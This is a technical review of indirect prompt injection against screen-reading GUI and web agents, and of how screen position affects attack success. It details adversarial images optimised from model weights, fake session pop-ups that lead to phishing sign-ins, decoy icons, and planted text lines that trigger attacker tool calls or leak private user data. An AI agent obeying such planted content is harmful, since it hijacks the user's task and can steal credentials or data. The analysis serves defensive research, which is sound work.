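# Defences against indirect prompt injection in GUI and web agents, and what screen position implies for them

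## How agents that read screens come to follow a stranger's instructions

A GUI agent is a program that uses an AI model to operate a graphical interface for someone. It reads the screen, chooses an action, and clicks, types or scrolls. When people use these agents for tasks on the web, the agents have to read pages that other people wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in those pages so that the user's agent does what the attacker wants. The user types nothing harmful and may never look at the page.

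A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the small units of its input, according to Google's guidance for Chrome developers (2026). Nothing in that sequence reliably separates what the user asked for from what the page contains. Commands on a web page or inside an image may therefore override the user's own, as Anthropic warns in *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers who let the model Claude control a desktop.

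### A booking page, from server to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest room in Lisbon, and the agent opens a hotel-booking page. The site's operator wrote most of the page, but a stranger has bought its advertisement slot. The stranger could fill the slot with an optimised image, such as a picture of a swimming pool whose pixels have been tuned by computer until a model responds to it in a chosen way, while a person still sees a swimming pool. Or the stranger could use the slot to raise a false "session expired" notice whose sign-in button leads to the stranger's own site. Researchers have tested similar attacks. *MIRAGE* (2026) places optimised images inside ad cards. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) laid six different pop-ups, one of them a session notice, over screenshots of ten websites,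 including Booking.

The browser fetches the HTML and builds the DOM, the tree of elements from which it will draw the page. At this point, any program can inspect the web address behind the sign-in button as ordinary text. The browser then draws the tree as pixels, which leave out the address, comments, metadata and everything else that browsers do not display. It also sets the position of each element at this stage, but these positions hold only for this visit because content loads late, results change order, and the layout shifts around them.

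Next, the agent's software captures a screenshot and often shrinks it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the Claude 4.6 models accept images of at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total, and the service scales down anything larger before passing it to the model. The limit for Opus 4.7 is 3.75 megapixels. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 × 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 screenshot. Small print that a person can read on the monitor may therefore be illegible in the image the model receives.

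The model then encodes the image as tokens, and the content of one region can spread into the tokens of others. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) reports experiments on documents with a planted command, given to a model either as text or as an image of the page. The experimenters blocked every other position in the model from drawing on the tokens of the region that held the command. This stopped the command when the document was text. When it was an image, the command worked almost as well as before, because the encoding had already carried it into tokens elsewhere, and only blocking the whole page stopped it. The experiments used documents rather than live websites, but if screenshots behave the same way, blanking a suspicious region's pixels before encoding would prevent this spread, whereas discarding its tokens afterwards would be too late.

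The model now has the task, the encoded screenshot and a record of earlier steps, and it writes an answer, often a recommended action with a short explanation. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent's software then discards the explanation and carries out the action in the browser. The page changes and the loop begins again. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same turn as three functions. A model *M* maps the screenshot *I*, the task *b* and the history *h* to an output, *y* = *M*(*I*, *b*, *h*). A parser *P* turns the output into an action, *a* = *P*(*y*). The environment then moves to a new state, *E*′ = *T*(*E*, *a*). The user's task *b* stays the same throughout the loop, but a stranger can write into the screenshot *I* at every turn.

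Agents differ in what they receive along with *I*. Zhang and colleagues use the term computer-use agent (CUA) for one that gets only a screenshot from the page and clicks by giving screen coordinates. Their browser-use agent (BUA) also gets a numbered list of interactive elements, each with its role (button, link, text field) and label, and chooses an element by number. Anthropic offers developers both kinds of access. Its computer use tool takes coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot, and a separate browser use tool reads and acts on the page itself.

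On the booking page, a CUA has to locate a hotel's card on the screen. This step is called grounding, and an error in it makes the agent click on something else. A BUA selects from a numbered list, so it does not miss by a few pixels, but it can pick the wrong number, and the numbering may change from one rendering to the next. The BUA's extra information does not help with the false notice, because the list gives numbers, roles and labels but not where a button leads. A BUA of this kind therefore has no more access to the stranger's address than a CUA has, even though the address is in the HTML from which the list was made.

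### Who can write on the page

The ad slot is one of many places where an attacker can put instructions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names malicious sites, third-party content in frames (pages embedded in other pages) and user reviews. Sellers write their own shop pages and anyone can send an email, so Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, could build 306 test attacks without assuming that the attacker had broken into a system. Han and colleagues let their attacker control only a single picture, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photo.

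These openings differ in what a stranger can add through them. A guest who reviews a hotel can usually supply only text, in a box the site designed. A hotelier also supplies photographs, so the optimised image could just as easily arrive in a hotel's own listing. To show the false session notice, the stranger needs a way to draw on top of the page, such as an ad that is allowed to run its own code.

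Browsers enforce a same-origin policy that separates websites that do not trust each other, so an ad in a frame cannot directly read or operate the booking form beside it. An agent, however, reads and acts on both. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes how a malicious frame, such as an ad, can use the agent to attack the page around it. A computer-use agent that works from screenshots is not given the frame's boundaries, so it can distinguish an ad from the site's own controls only by appearance.

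### Attacks on perception and attacks on reasoning

The pool picture and the session notice exploit different failures. A perception-level attack makes the agent misread or mislocate what is on the screen. In a reasoning-level attack, the agent reads the screen correctly, but the content persuades or instructs it to do the wrong thing. Han and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that rely on the agent following injected instructions from attacks that interfere with how it visually identifies elements.

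One way to sort most cases is to imagine giving the agent a faithful transcript of the screen instead of the screenshot, with every word, button and picture in its place. If the transcript would still mislead the agent, the attack is on its reasoning. The optimised image would no longer work, because the transcript would describe it only as "advertisement, photograph of a swimming pool". The session notice would still work, because the attack is in its words, which the transcript preserves.

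This working definition sorts attacks by how they enter the agent, regardless of what they lead to, and some cases are hard to classify. The image patches of Liu and colleagues make a model write out a terminal command in the middle of a harmless task. The model seems to be obeying an instruction, but a transcript of the page would contain none, so the patches count as attacks on perception. Text too faint for people but legible to a model is a hybrid, because a human transcriber would leave it out and a machine might include it. The session notice is also hard to classify, because the decisive fact, the address behind the button, is not on the screen. An agent could reason well from everything it sees and still click, though it might also notice that comparing room prices does not require signing in.

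The distinction helps predict which defences can work. Improving an agent's perception can at best give it an accurate transcript of the screen, and a reasoning-level attack can work even when the transcript is accurate. A filter that looks for suspicious wording will find none in a picture of a pool.

### Placement sensitivity

The stranger on the booking page did not choose where the ad slot is. Whether that matters is a question about attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. Placement sensitivity is the highest ASR minus the lowest over a set of positions *p*, with the content held fixed:

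*S* = max ASR(*p*) − min ASR(*p*)

An attack that succeeds in 60% of trials at the top of a page and 15% in the footer has a placement sensitivity of 45 points. A low value can mean that the attack works everywhere or that it works nowhere, so it is not reassuring by itself. Chance also inflates the measure. With four positions, 20 trials at each and a true success rate of 50% at every position, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is still about 23 points.

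An attack can depend on the exact coordinates of an image on the screen. An optimised image is a pattern of pixel values, and moving or rescaling it may change the values that reach the model. Liu and colleagues trained their 700 × 500 pixel patches for a fixed region of each page and displayed them there. *MIRAGE* is less effective when the agent works at a different screen resolution. But this dependence comes from how the attacker made the image, and a more careful attacker can reduce it. Han and colleagues varied the slot and the neighbouring items while optimising, and they report an average attack success rate of 91.9% on pages where the attacker could not know the position in advance.

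Whether an agent follows planted text also depends on whether it can see the text. A CUA cannot see content below the edge of the screenshot until it scrolls, and small or pale content may be lost in the capture. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) measured how often text planted in an image led a model to make the attacker's tool call. With the text at the top of the image in the default rendering, the ASR was 47% against both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It fell to 7% and 5% respectively when the text was 8 pixels high, and to 0% for both when the text's background nearly matched the page colour. When the text was moved away from the top, the ASR was 1–18% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0–14% for GPT-5.5, giving placement sensitivities of 46 and 47 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro was much more vulnerable in the same positions, at 36–63%. Legibility alone does not explain the effect of position, because text of the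 same size and contrast should be as readable in the middle of an image as at the top.

Part of the remainder may come from the apparent author or role of the region. The same line looks like the site's own announcement at the top of a page and like a guest's opinion among the reviews. The evidence for this is weaker. Cao and colleagues suspect that their pop-ups were less effective on copies of BBC pages partly because pop-ups are out of place there, but the user's task also differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the drop. On the booking page, coordinates would probably matter mainly for the optimised image, and the apparent author mainly for the session notice.

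### Counting successes and false alarms

An ASR depends on what the experimenters counted as success. Liu and colleagues report three rates for the same set of attacks. In offline tests, the model's output contained the target text in 84.5% of cases. In live runs, the agent's software recognised the output as the target action in 47.0% of cases, and files, settings or services on the machine changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%. Han and colleagues re-tested two earlier image attacks, judging success by the browser action the agent executed, and neither attack averaged more than 17.4%.

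Zhang and colleagues distinguish three stages of an attack. In diversion, the agent reaches the attacker's page; in engagement, it interacts with that page; and in compromise, it completes the attacker's objective. An agent that clicks the button on the false session notice and then turns back counts as diverted, but if it types into the false sign-in form, it counts as compromised. Anyone comparing two defences has to check that both papers counted an attack as successful at the same stage.

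Evaluating a defence also requires measuring its false alarm rate, the share of harmless pages or actions that it blocks. Software that blocks every page reduces the attack success rate to zero, but it also stops the agent from doing its task. The practical effect of a given false alarm rate depends on how rare real injections are.

### How common injections are on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion URLs in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 tell-tale phrases. After sorting the matches by grouping and manual review, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. Few came from strangers like the one in the booking example. Site operators added 80.6% of them, many apparently to ward off or corrupt automated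 scrapers. Third-party contributors such as job advertisers accounted for 17.6%, and users' comments for 1.8%.

Most of these injections would never reach a CUA. In a wider set of 15,387, which includes results from two other search services, about 70% were in channels that browsers do not display, such as HTTP headers. When the team loaded the pages containing the rest, about a third of the injections it looked for had since disappeared. It found 236 visible on screen, 69% of them at the top left.

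Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots for prompt injections and found pranks, attempts to win favour in AI-written search answers, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't publish a total, so it is unclear how many there were to begin with.

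Injections are so rare, at eight pages in a million, that a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages would stop about 10,000 of them for every eight pages that carry an injection. Simple phrase-matching produces many false alarms. More than half of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were harmless, and Google found that most hits from a naive search were benign, many of them articles and papers about prompt injection.

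The pages an agent visits are not a random sample of the web, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. The larger gap is that both teams started from known phrases. Neither search could have found the two attacks on the booking page, because the optimised picture of a pool and the plausible session notice contain no such phrase. The figure of eight in a million is therefore a lower bound only for blunt, written-out commands.

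## Attacks on what the agent sees, and their dependence on position

The tuned picture of a swimming pool works because of how a model turns pixels into an answer, not because it contains an instruction. For the same reason, it can stop working when its position on the screen changes.

### How a small image changes a model's output

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, divides the screenshot into a grid of small squares and turns these into tokens. It then assigns a probability to each possible next token of its answer. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would affect the probability of a particular answer. An attacker with the weights can therefore choose an answer and repeatedly adjust the pixels of an ordinary picture to make that answer more probable.

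Formally, the attacker looks for a change *δ* to the pixels in their own region that minimises a loss:

*L*(*δ*) = −log *P*(*t* | *I* + *δ*, *b*), with |*δ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel

*I* and *b* are again the screenshot and the user's task, and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. The limit *ε* keeps the picture looking ordinary to people but also weakens the attack. Han and colleagues usually let each colour value change by up to 16 on a scale of 255, which gave an ASR of 93.8% in a test on shopping tasks. Halving the limit reduced the ASR to 73.2%.

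It may seem odd that a picture in one corner of the screen can outweigh everything else on it. *MIRAGE* explains this through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much to draw on each part of its input. Each square *i* gets a relevance score *s*ᵢ, and its weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights add up to one, so any weight the attacker's squares gain comes from the rest of the page. Suppose a screenshot has 1,000 squares with equal scores and the attacker's picture covers 50 of them. The picture gets 5% of the weight. If the attacker raises each of those 50 scores by 5, the picture's share rises to about 89%.

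That calculation shows that a small region can dominate, but not that it does so in real attacks. *MIRAGE* includes a heat map of one model's attention, but describes it as only a conceptual reference. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It presents an attack called Chameleon, whose images were trained with and without an extra term that rewards attention on the attacker's region. The extra term raised the average ASR from 28.04% to 32.60% on OS-Atlas-Base-7B, an open model made for operating interfaces, and from 42.62% to 50.07% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a general-purpose model. Drawing attention to the image seems to help, although most of the attack's success did not need the extra term.

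The grid of squares stays fixed when the picture moves, so a shift of a few pixels gives each square a different mixture of pixels from the one the attacker tuned. Scaling the screenshot blends neighbouring pixels, which changes the tuned values directly. The surroundings also matter, because a bright banner or a rival hotel's photograph competes with the picture for the agent's attention.

*Magnetic Ads*, a University of Washington course paper by Navot, describes an attack that was sensitive to scaling but apparently not to position. Navot altered advertisements invisibly so that an object detector would find a page's search bar or "Buy Now" button inside the ad. The ads stopped working on devices with a different resolution, or when the model's preprocessing changed slightly. Navot says they kept working when moved around the page, but gives no figures. The detector was a small one that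 Navot had trained on about 60 screenshots. Detectors of this type apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which may make them less sensitive to position than a VLM, so the observation is weak evidence about agents.

### An image that works at one coordinate

Liu and colleagues directly measured how an image attack depends on position. They trained an image for one place on a web page, with its top-left corner 361 pixels from the left and 165 from the top, then tested it there and at the eight surrounding positions in a 3 × 3 grid. The model produced the attacker's target text in 11 of 12 trials at the trained position and in 0 of 96 across the eight shifted positions.

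The placement sensitivity is therefore 92 percentage points. With only twelve trials at the trained coordinate, the true success rate there could plausibly be as low as 62%. The estimate of zero at the shifted positions is more certain, because 96 failures make a true rate above about 3% unlikely if the trials were independent. Random images in the same place did not reliably produce the target text either, so the effect needed both the tuned pixels and the right location.

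The position test counts only whether the model produced the text, the first of the three stages at which Liu and colleagues measure success. The rates at these stages differ widely from model to model, with 120 cases for each:

| Model | Text produced | Action accepted | Consequence achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
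| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text every time but never completed the attack. In live runs it clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same interface actions. The 11 successes at the trained coordinate therefore do not amount to 11 compromised machines. The difference between writing a command and executing it matters less for the shifted positions, since an image that never gets the model to write the command is unlikely to get the agent to execute it.

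Small changes in the image may cause some of the drop from the first column, which comes from offline tests, to the others. The researchers name rendering, cropping, compression and minor layout changes as causes of failure in the live runs. Even an image at the exact coordinate the attacker trained it for can reach the model with altered pixels.

### Training an image for many positions

Liu and colleagues' image appeared in only one position during training, so its failure at other positions is unsurprising. An attacker who uploads a product photograph to a shop has good reason to prepare for it to appear in different positions. For instance, two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com showed the same picture in different places and beside different products.

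Chameleon trains for this. Its designers had a language model turn each of six real websites into an empty template, and their software filled the template with items drawn from more than 5,000 per site on average. Every training step used a new page, with the attacker's image in a new place. The attacker now minimises the average loss over positions *p* and surroundings *c*:

E₍ₚ,꜀₎ [*L*(*δ*; *p*, *c*)]

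An image that works at only one coordinate does badly on this average, so training favours pixel patterns that survive a move.

On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, Chameleon's average attack success rate over the six sites was 32.60%, compared with 6.81% for an image trained on 12 handmade screenshots and 5.26% for one optimised without any page around it. Chameleon also outperformed the image optimised without a page on Qwen2-VL-7B (16.62% against 4.61%) and LLaVA-1.5-13B (50.07% against 6.42%). Much of the improvement came from the variety of the training pages. When the researchers replaced the simulated pages with 100 screenshots they had collected by hand, Chameleon's rate on OS-Atlas-Base-7B fell to 16.68%.

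Attackers can thus reduce the coordinate dependence of optimised images, and a defender who relies on it is assuming they won't try. But the rise from 5.26% to 32.60% does not measure the effect of position alone, because the weaker method was also trained without any surrounding page content. The test pages had different pictures and tasks from the training pages but came from the same simulator, which probably inflates Chameleon's results. Success required an exact match with the target command, so these rates correspond to the first column of the table above. In a single live demonstration, an agent on an isolated copy of a music site opened the attacker's promotional page instead of a playlist.

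Han and colleagues tested the effects of position and surroundings separately for their attack, WebMirage, which is unrelated to *MIRAGE*. They used 420 shopping tasks in which four items on the page could satisfy the request, one of them the attacker's. When the neighbouring pictures stayed the same, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.8% with no change of position to 85.6% with three shifts. When the attacker's picture stayed in the same position, the ASR was 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour and 91.4% with three. When both position and neighbours changed, the ASR with three shifts was 80.0%.

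Moving the picture thus lowered WebMirage's success rate by about 11 points, compared with 92 for Liu and colleagues' image. The comparison favours WebMirage, because its picture moved only between slots of similar size that hold the same kind of item, and the attack was trained on such moves. Still, a hostile seller's picture would be likely to appear in a product grid, and shuffling the results there gave little protection. The attack's headline average of 91.9% does not show the effect of position, because it comes from pages that kept the slot and neighbours used in training.

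For agents that choose from a list of elements, as those in this study do, moving an item can also change its label. An image trained to make the model answer "3" fails if the attacker's product is now number 5. WebMirage works out the correct label for every training page. Han and colleagues also adapted Chameleon to these agents, and on unfamiliar pages its success rate never exceeded 12.5%. However, their adaptation aimed at one fixed label, whereas the original aimed at a web address, which stays the same wherever the image appears, so the low figure probably understates how well Chameleon could be adapted to such agents.

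The size of the slot also seems to matter. WebMirage did worst on home-service sites, at 69–80% depending on the model, compared with 87% or more in the other categories. Listings on home-service sites often have smaller thumbnails, which give the attacker fewer pixels to tune. Han and colleagues note that requests on these sites also depend more on attributes, such as a babysitter's experience, than on appearance, so thumbnail size may not fully explain the lower rates.

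*MIRAGE* does not test the effect of position. Each of its images stayed in a chosen region of about 300 × 300 pixels on a screenshot of fixed resolution. In this setup, the agent SeeAct chose both the attacker's action and the attacker's element in 70.2–97.2% of tasks, depending on the open model used. The researchers suggest that randomly resizing and cropping the page during training would fix the attack's weakness at other resolutions, but they did not test this.

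On the booking page, a hotel's listing moves up and down the search results, so its owner would have to train the attack image to work at different positions. The buyer of a banner that always appears in the same place would mainly have to guess the user's window size and resolution. Randomly shifting the screenshot before the model reads it is meant to disrupt images trained for a fixed position, and should be less effective against those trained for many.

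### Decoys that carry no instruction

An attacker can also mislead grounding without tuning any pixels. Suppose the agent looks for a magnifying glass to click the search button on the booking page. If the ad beside the form contains another magnifying glass, the agent may click that one. The decoy is harmless in itself and contains no command for a filter to detect. An accurate transcript that gave each icon's position and owner would usually let the agent tell the two apart, so this is mostly an attack on perception.

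Navot tried a crude version, with ads that contained fake page elements. For each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, Navot needed fewer than five queries to make an ad that fooled the model in three out of three attempts. In each attempt, Navot asked the model where to click to get a deal. People would probably have recognised these ads as tricks, and all three models are now old.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys on a much larger scale, with 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. A model examined each screenshot and proposed which icons to add and where. Software then pasted in the closest matches from a collection of icons from real interfaces. If the agent still clicked correctly, the search kept the most promising icons and added more. The added icons could not cover the correct element or look almost identical to it.

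An attack counted as successful if any of up to 15 altered screenshots made the agent miss an element that it had found on the clean screen. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 22.24%, compared with about 3.23% for randomly chosen icons in random places. On the most resistant models, the chosen decoys succeeded 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as random ones. Allowing 15 attempts favours the attacker, and after the first three the rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7.03%.

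Those multiples don't isolate the effect of position, because the random condition changed both the icons and their places. A separate comparison kept the well-chosen icons and randomised only their positions. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the ASR was 33.0% for the full method, 27.4% for well-chosen icons in random places, and about 7.6% for random icons in random places. Choosing the icon therefore added about 20 points, and choosing its place added about 6. Across Yang and colleagues' four comparisons, placement added between 5.6 and 9.0 points.

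Placing the decoy close to the true target probably accounts for some of the 6 to 9 points, but nobody varied the decoy's distance while holding everything else fixed. The search did suggest places next to the correct element, and the agents' wrong clicks tended to land nearer to that element than under random decoys. The median distance from the correct element to the click fell from 416 to 268 pixels on GUI-Owl-7B, with icons chosen against that model, and from 254 to 211 on UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These figures don't measure how far the decoy was from the element. A defence that inspected only the area around the intended button would leave most of the attack in place, since good decoys placed at random already achieved 27.4%.

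Only some missed clicks land on something the attacker controls. When Yang and colleagues counted only clicks that landed on a decoy, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 22.2% to 15.3%. Random icons also caused misses, but agents hardly ever clicked on them. In further attempts on screenshots where an attack had already worked once, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked a chosen decoy 22.73% of the time and a random one 0.75% of the time. An attacker can therefore use a chosen decoy to steer an agent to a particular place, as well as to make it fail at its task.

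The attacker in the experiment had advantages that the stranger on the booking page lacks. The search had access to the user's next step and the location of the correct element, and it could paste icons anywhere on the screen. Someone who buys an ad can guess that visitors will press "Search", but can place a decoy only inside the ad. It is not known how far the success rate would fall under that restriction.

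### Access to weights, and transfer to closed models

The optimised images in all four attacks were computed from a model's weights. Liu and colleagues made a separate image for each of their five models and tested it only on that model. Navot's invisible ads also required access to the weights, but the lookalike ads and Yang and colleagues' icons did not.

An attacker without the target's weights can train an image on one model and use it against another. WebMirage achieved an ASR of 81.2–93.5% when its images were transferred between versions or variants of the same family, such as Phi-3 Vision and Phi-3.5 Vision. A company that adapts a public model and keeps its own version secret may therefore gain little protection. Chameleon transferred less well within a family. An image trained on Qwen2-VL-7B worked in 14.11% of trials on OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which is derived from it, and the rate in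 the reverse direction was 19.17%.

When transferred between unrelated open models, WebMirage's attacks had a success rate of 4.5–23.8% and *MIRAGE*'s 8.4–14.6%. Chameleon scored 0% in every pairing that involved LLaVA-1.5-13B. WebMirage's images did make the attacker's command more probable on every unrelated model tested, but usually not enough for the agent to act on it. Images trained on several models at once might transfer better.

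Only *MIRAGE* gives figures for closed models. Images trained on LLaVA had an ASR of 8.4% against GPT-5.4 and 13.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below the rates on the models the attackers had tuned them for. A plain written command in the same region reached 13.5% against GPT-5.4, and the best written command against Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 12.3%. On these figures, an attacker facing a closed model had little reason to optimise an image. *Repeat-After-Me* likewise found that gradient-based images failed to transfer.

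Decoys transfer between models much more easily than optimised images do. Icons chosen against UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B did about equally well against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 22.24% and 21.91% respectively, although neither search had access to Claude's weights. Decoys exploit the resemblance between interface elements that any model has to tell apart, rather than the weights of one model. For agents that run on closed models, lookalike elements are currently the better-documented threat to perception. Optimised images are also a threat to agents that run on open-weight models or their close relatives.

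## Attacks on what the agent decides, and their dependence on position

The false session notice on the booking page relies on its wording, which stays the same wherever the notice appears. Moving it should therefore weaken it less than moving an optimised image would weaken the image, unless the agent believes a message partly because of where it appears on the screen. In one study, position made almost no difference to the pop-ups, but in *Repeat-After-Me* it had a large effect on single lines of text.

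### Moving and rewording a pop-up

In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker gains more by changing a pop-up's appearance or its message. They laid pop-ups over copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube pages, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button. In a pilot on 100 tasks, they kept the message fixed and used three pop-up sizes, from 300 × 150 to 720 × 300 pixels, three horizontal positions, and black or red text. Across these 18 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and from 28.3% to 40.0% for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images.

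The spreads of 6.1 and 11.7 points are across combinations of size, colour and position, so the observed effect of position alone can't have been larger. Chance could explain both spreads. With 100 independent trials per combination and no real differences, the highest and lowest of 18 results would typically be about 13 points apart for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17 for GPT-4V. A figure such as 13.3% implies that the number of trials was not exactly 100, but even 200 would give expected spreads of about 10 and 12 points. Using the same tasks in every combination should reduce this noise somewhat, but the pilot still gives no clear sign that any of the three features mattered.

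Rewording the message had a much larger effect. When an agent closed the pop-up, the researchers' software rewrote the message to look more official, and when the agent ignored it, the software made it more urgent. One or two rewrites were usually enough. The software then turned the successful rewrites into general rules and used those rules to write new messages without access to the user's request. The average ASR rose from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V. Many effective messages presented the pop-up as an obstacle the agent had to clear before continuing the user's task, much as the session notice does.

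These gains come from the full set of 252 tasks, not the pilot. GPT-4V's starting rate of 23.6% is lower than every rate it had in the pilot, so the two experiments must have differed in their tasks, their messages or both. That discrepancy is too small to explain gains of 52 and 38 points. On Gmail, however, rewording reduced GPT-4V's ASR from 26.4% to 18.5%.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a pop-up's appearance, including its position, matters little once the agent can see it. Their pilot supports only the narrower claim that moving a weakly worded pop-up left or right makes little difference. They did not move it up or down or test the stronger messages in different positions. The weakly worded pop-up also succeeded in only 16% of trials, so a bad position could lower its ASR by at most 16 points.

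### Moving a single line of text

The attack in *Repeat-After-Me* was much plainer, a single line of text added to the image of a document about which the user had asked a question. It succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments. Another model refined the wording over as many as 1,600 queries for each of 100 tasks. The full results by position were:

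| Model | Top | Centre | Left | Right | Placement sensitivity | Same, without the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 18% | 1% | 7% | 46 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 0% | 14% | 6% | 47 points | 14 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85% | 63% | 36% | 45% | 49 points | 27 points |

With 100 tasks in each cell, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and the other positions. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most vulnerable model in every position, and its vulnerability also varied the most with position. The other positions ranked differently across models. The centre was the second-best place to attack Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but GPT-5.5 never made the attacker's call when the line was there.

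The test may exaggerate the advantage of the top position. In the main experiments, the attacking model refined every line at the top of the image. The researchers do not state whether they repeated this refinement at the other positions or only moved the finished lines there. If they only moved them, the comparison favoured the top, because each line had been selected for success there.

In a separate test, the finished lines stayed at the top but were less effective on different documents with different user questions. The ASR fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. With the line in the centre, Gemini-3.1-Pro's ASR was 63%, still above 56%, so the drop from 85% to 63% may come from disturbing a finely adjusted attack rather than from the central position itself. GPT-5.5's rates of 0–14% away from the top are well below 30%, which suggests that position itself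 had an effect on that model.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the direction in which the researchers moved the attack. Lu and colleagues moved their pop-ups only from side to side, whereas the largest differences in *Repeat-After-Me* are between the top and the other positions. Without the top, the placement sensitivities in *Repeat-After-Me* fall to 14–27 points, much closer to the 6.1 and 11.7 points for pop-ups. *Repeat-After-Me* does not specify whether its centre, left and right positions were at the same height, so differences in height might explain some of the remaining gap.

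Visibility explains another part. All the pop-ups were opaque and at least 300 pixels wide, so models could probably read them easily. Single lines of text can be too small for a model to read, as the low rates for 8-pixel text suggest. GPT-5.5's ASR recovered to 34% at 12 pixels and then stayed between 35% and 43% up to 24 pixels, which looks like a threshold. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose more gradually, to 19% at 14 pixels and 32% at 20. Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate showed no clear trend and was already 76% with the smallest text.

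The models also responded differently to contrast. The researchers faded the background behind the line from black towards the colour of the page in five steps. Claude Opus 4.7's ASR dropped from 26% to 0% between the second and third steps. GPT-5.5's fell from 30% to 13% between the same steps and reached 0% only at the last. Gemini-3.1-Pro's never fell below 77%, so at least one model could still read and act on the faintest text. A zero for another model may mean that it could not read the line or that it read the line and ignored it.

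A threshold of this kind fits the flat results for pop-ups, but not the drop when a line of text moves without changing size or contrast. The type of attack may explain the difference. A pop-up has a frame and a button and covers part of the page, so it looks like something to deal with wherever it appears. A bare line lacks these features, so its effect may depend more on the apparent role of the region around it.

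None of these papers tested the same words in both forms, but indirect evidence suggests that form matters. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted the same 35 messages into emails on a copy of Gmail, once with a button and once with a link. Across three models, agents clicked the button in 46–66% of trials and the link in 6–9%. If a button alone can raise the click rate by at least 40 percentage points, a pop-up with a button may depend less on a favourable position.

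The two studies also counted success differently. A click only had to land inside one rectangle, while a tool call had to be correct in every part. The stricter requirement can magnify a modest effect of position. Suppose a call has ten parts, and a model copies each part correctly with a probability of 93% when the line is at the top and 80% when it is elsewhere. The whole call is correct 48% of the time at the top (0.93¹⁰) and 11% elsewhere (0.80¹⁰). The published results by position count only complete calls, so they can't show whether the models were making small copying errors or ignoring the line.

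*Repeat-After-Me* also tested a second goal, in which the attacker tried to make the model reveal a private fact about the user. An answer counted as a success if it contained that fact anywhere. With the line at the top, the attack worked in 90% of trials against Claude Opus 4.7 and in 99% against each of the other two models. The researchers didn't repeat the position test for this easier goal. If they had, and moving the line had made little difference, the strict scoring of tool calls would be the likely cause of the large effect.

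The age of the models may also matter, since GPT-4V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are far older than the three models in the table. Developers may since have trained models to resist instructions inside images, so that newer models follow them only where their position makes them credible. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the least resistant of the three, kept 42–74% of its top rate in the other positions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 kept 0–38% of theirs. This pattern fits that explanation, but three models are too few to establish it, and GPT-4o, which is also old, was quite sensitive to placement in the file and tool tests described below.

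A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would put the same message in a pop-up and in a plain line, move both vertically and horizontally, and check whether each gets the agent to click and to make an exact tool call, on at least one old and one new model. None of these papers moved a pop-up up or down, tested a strongly worded pop-up in several places, or tried both forms of attack on the same model. For now, a defender should assume that the session notice can work anywhere on the screen. Plain text was weaker away from the top in three models reading documents, but a defence can't safely rely on that.

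### Position without pixels

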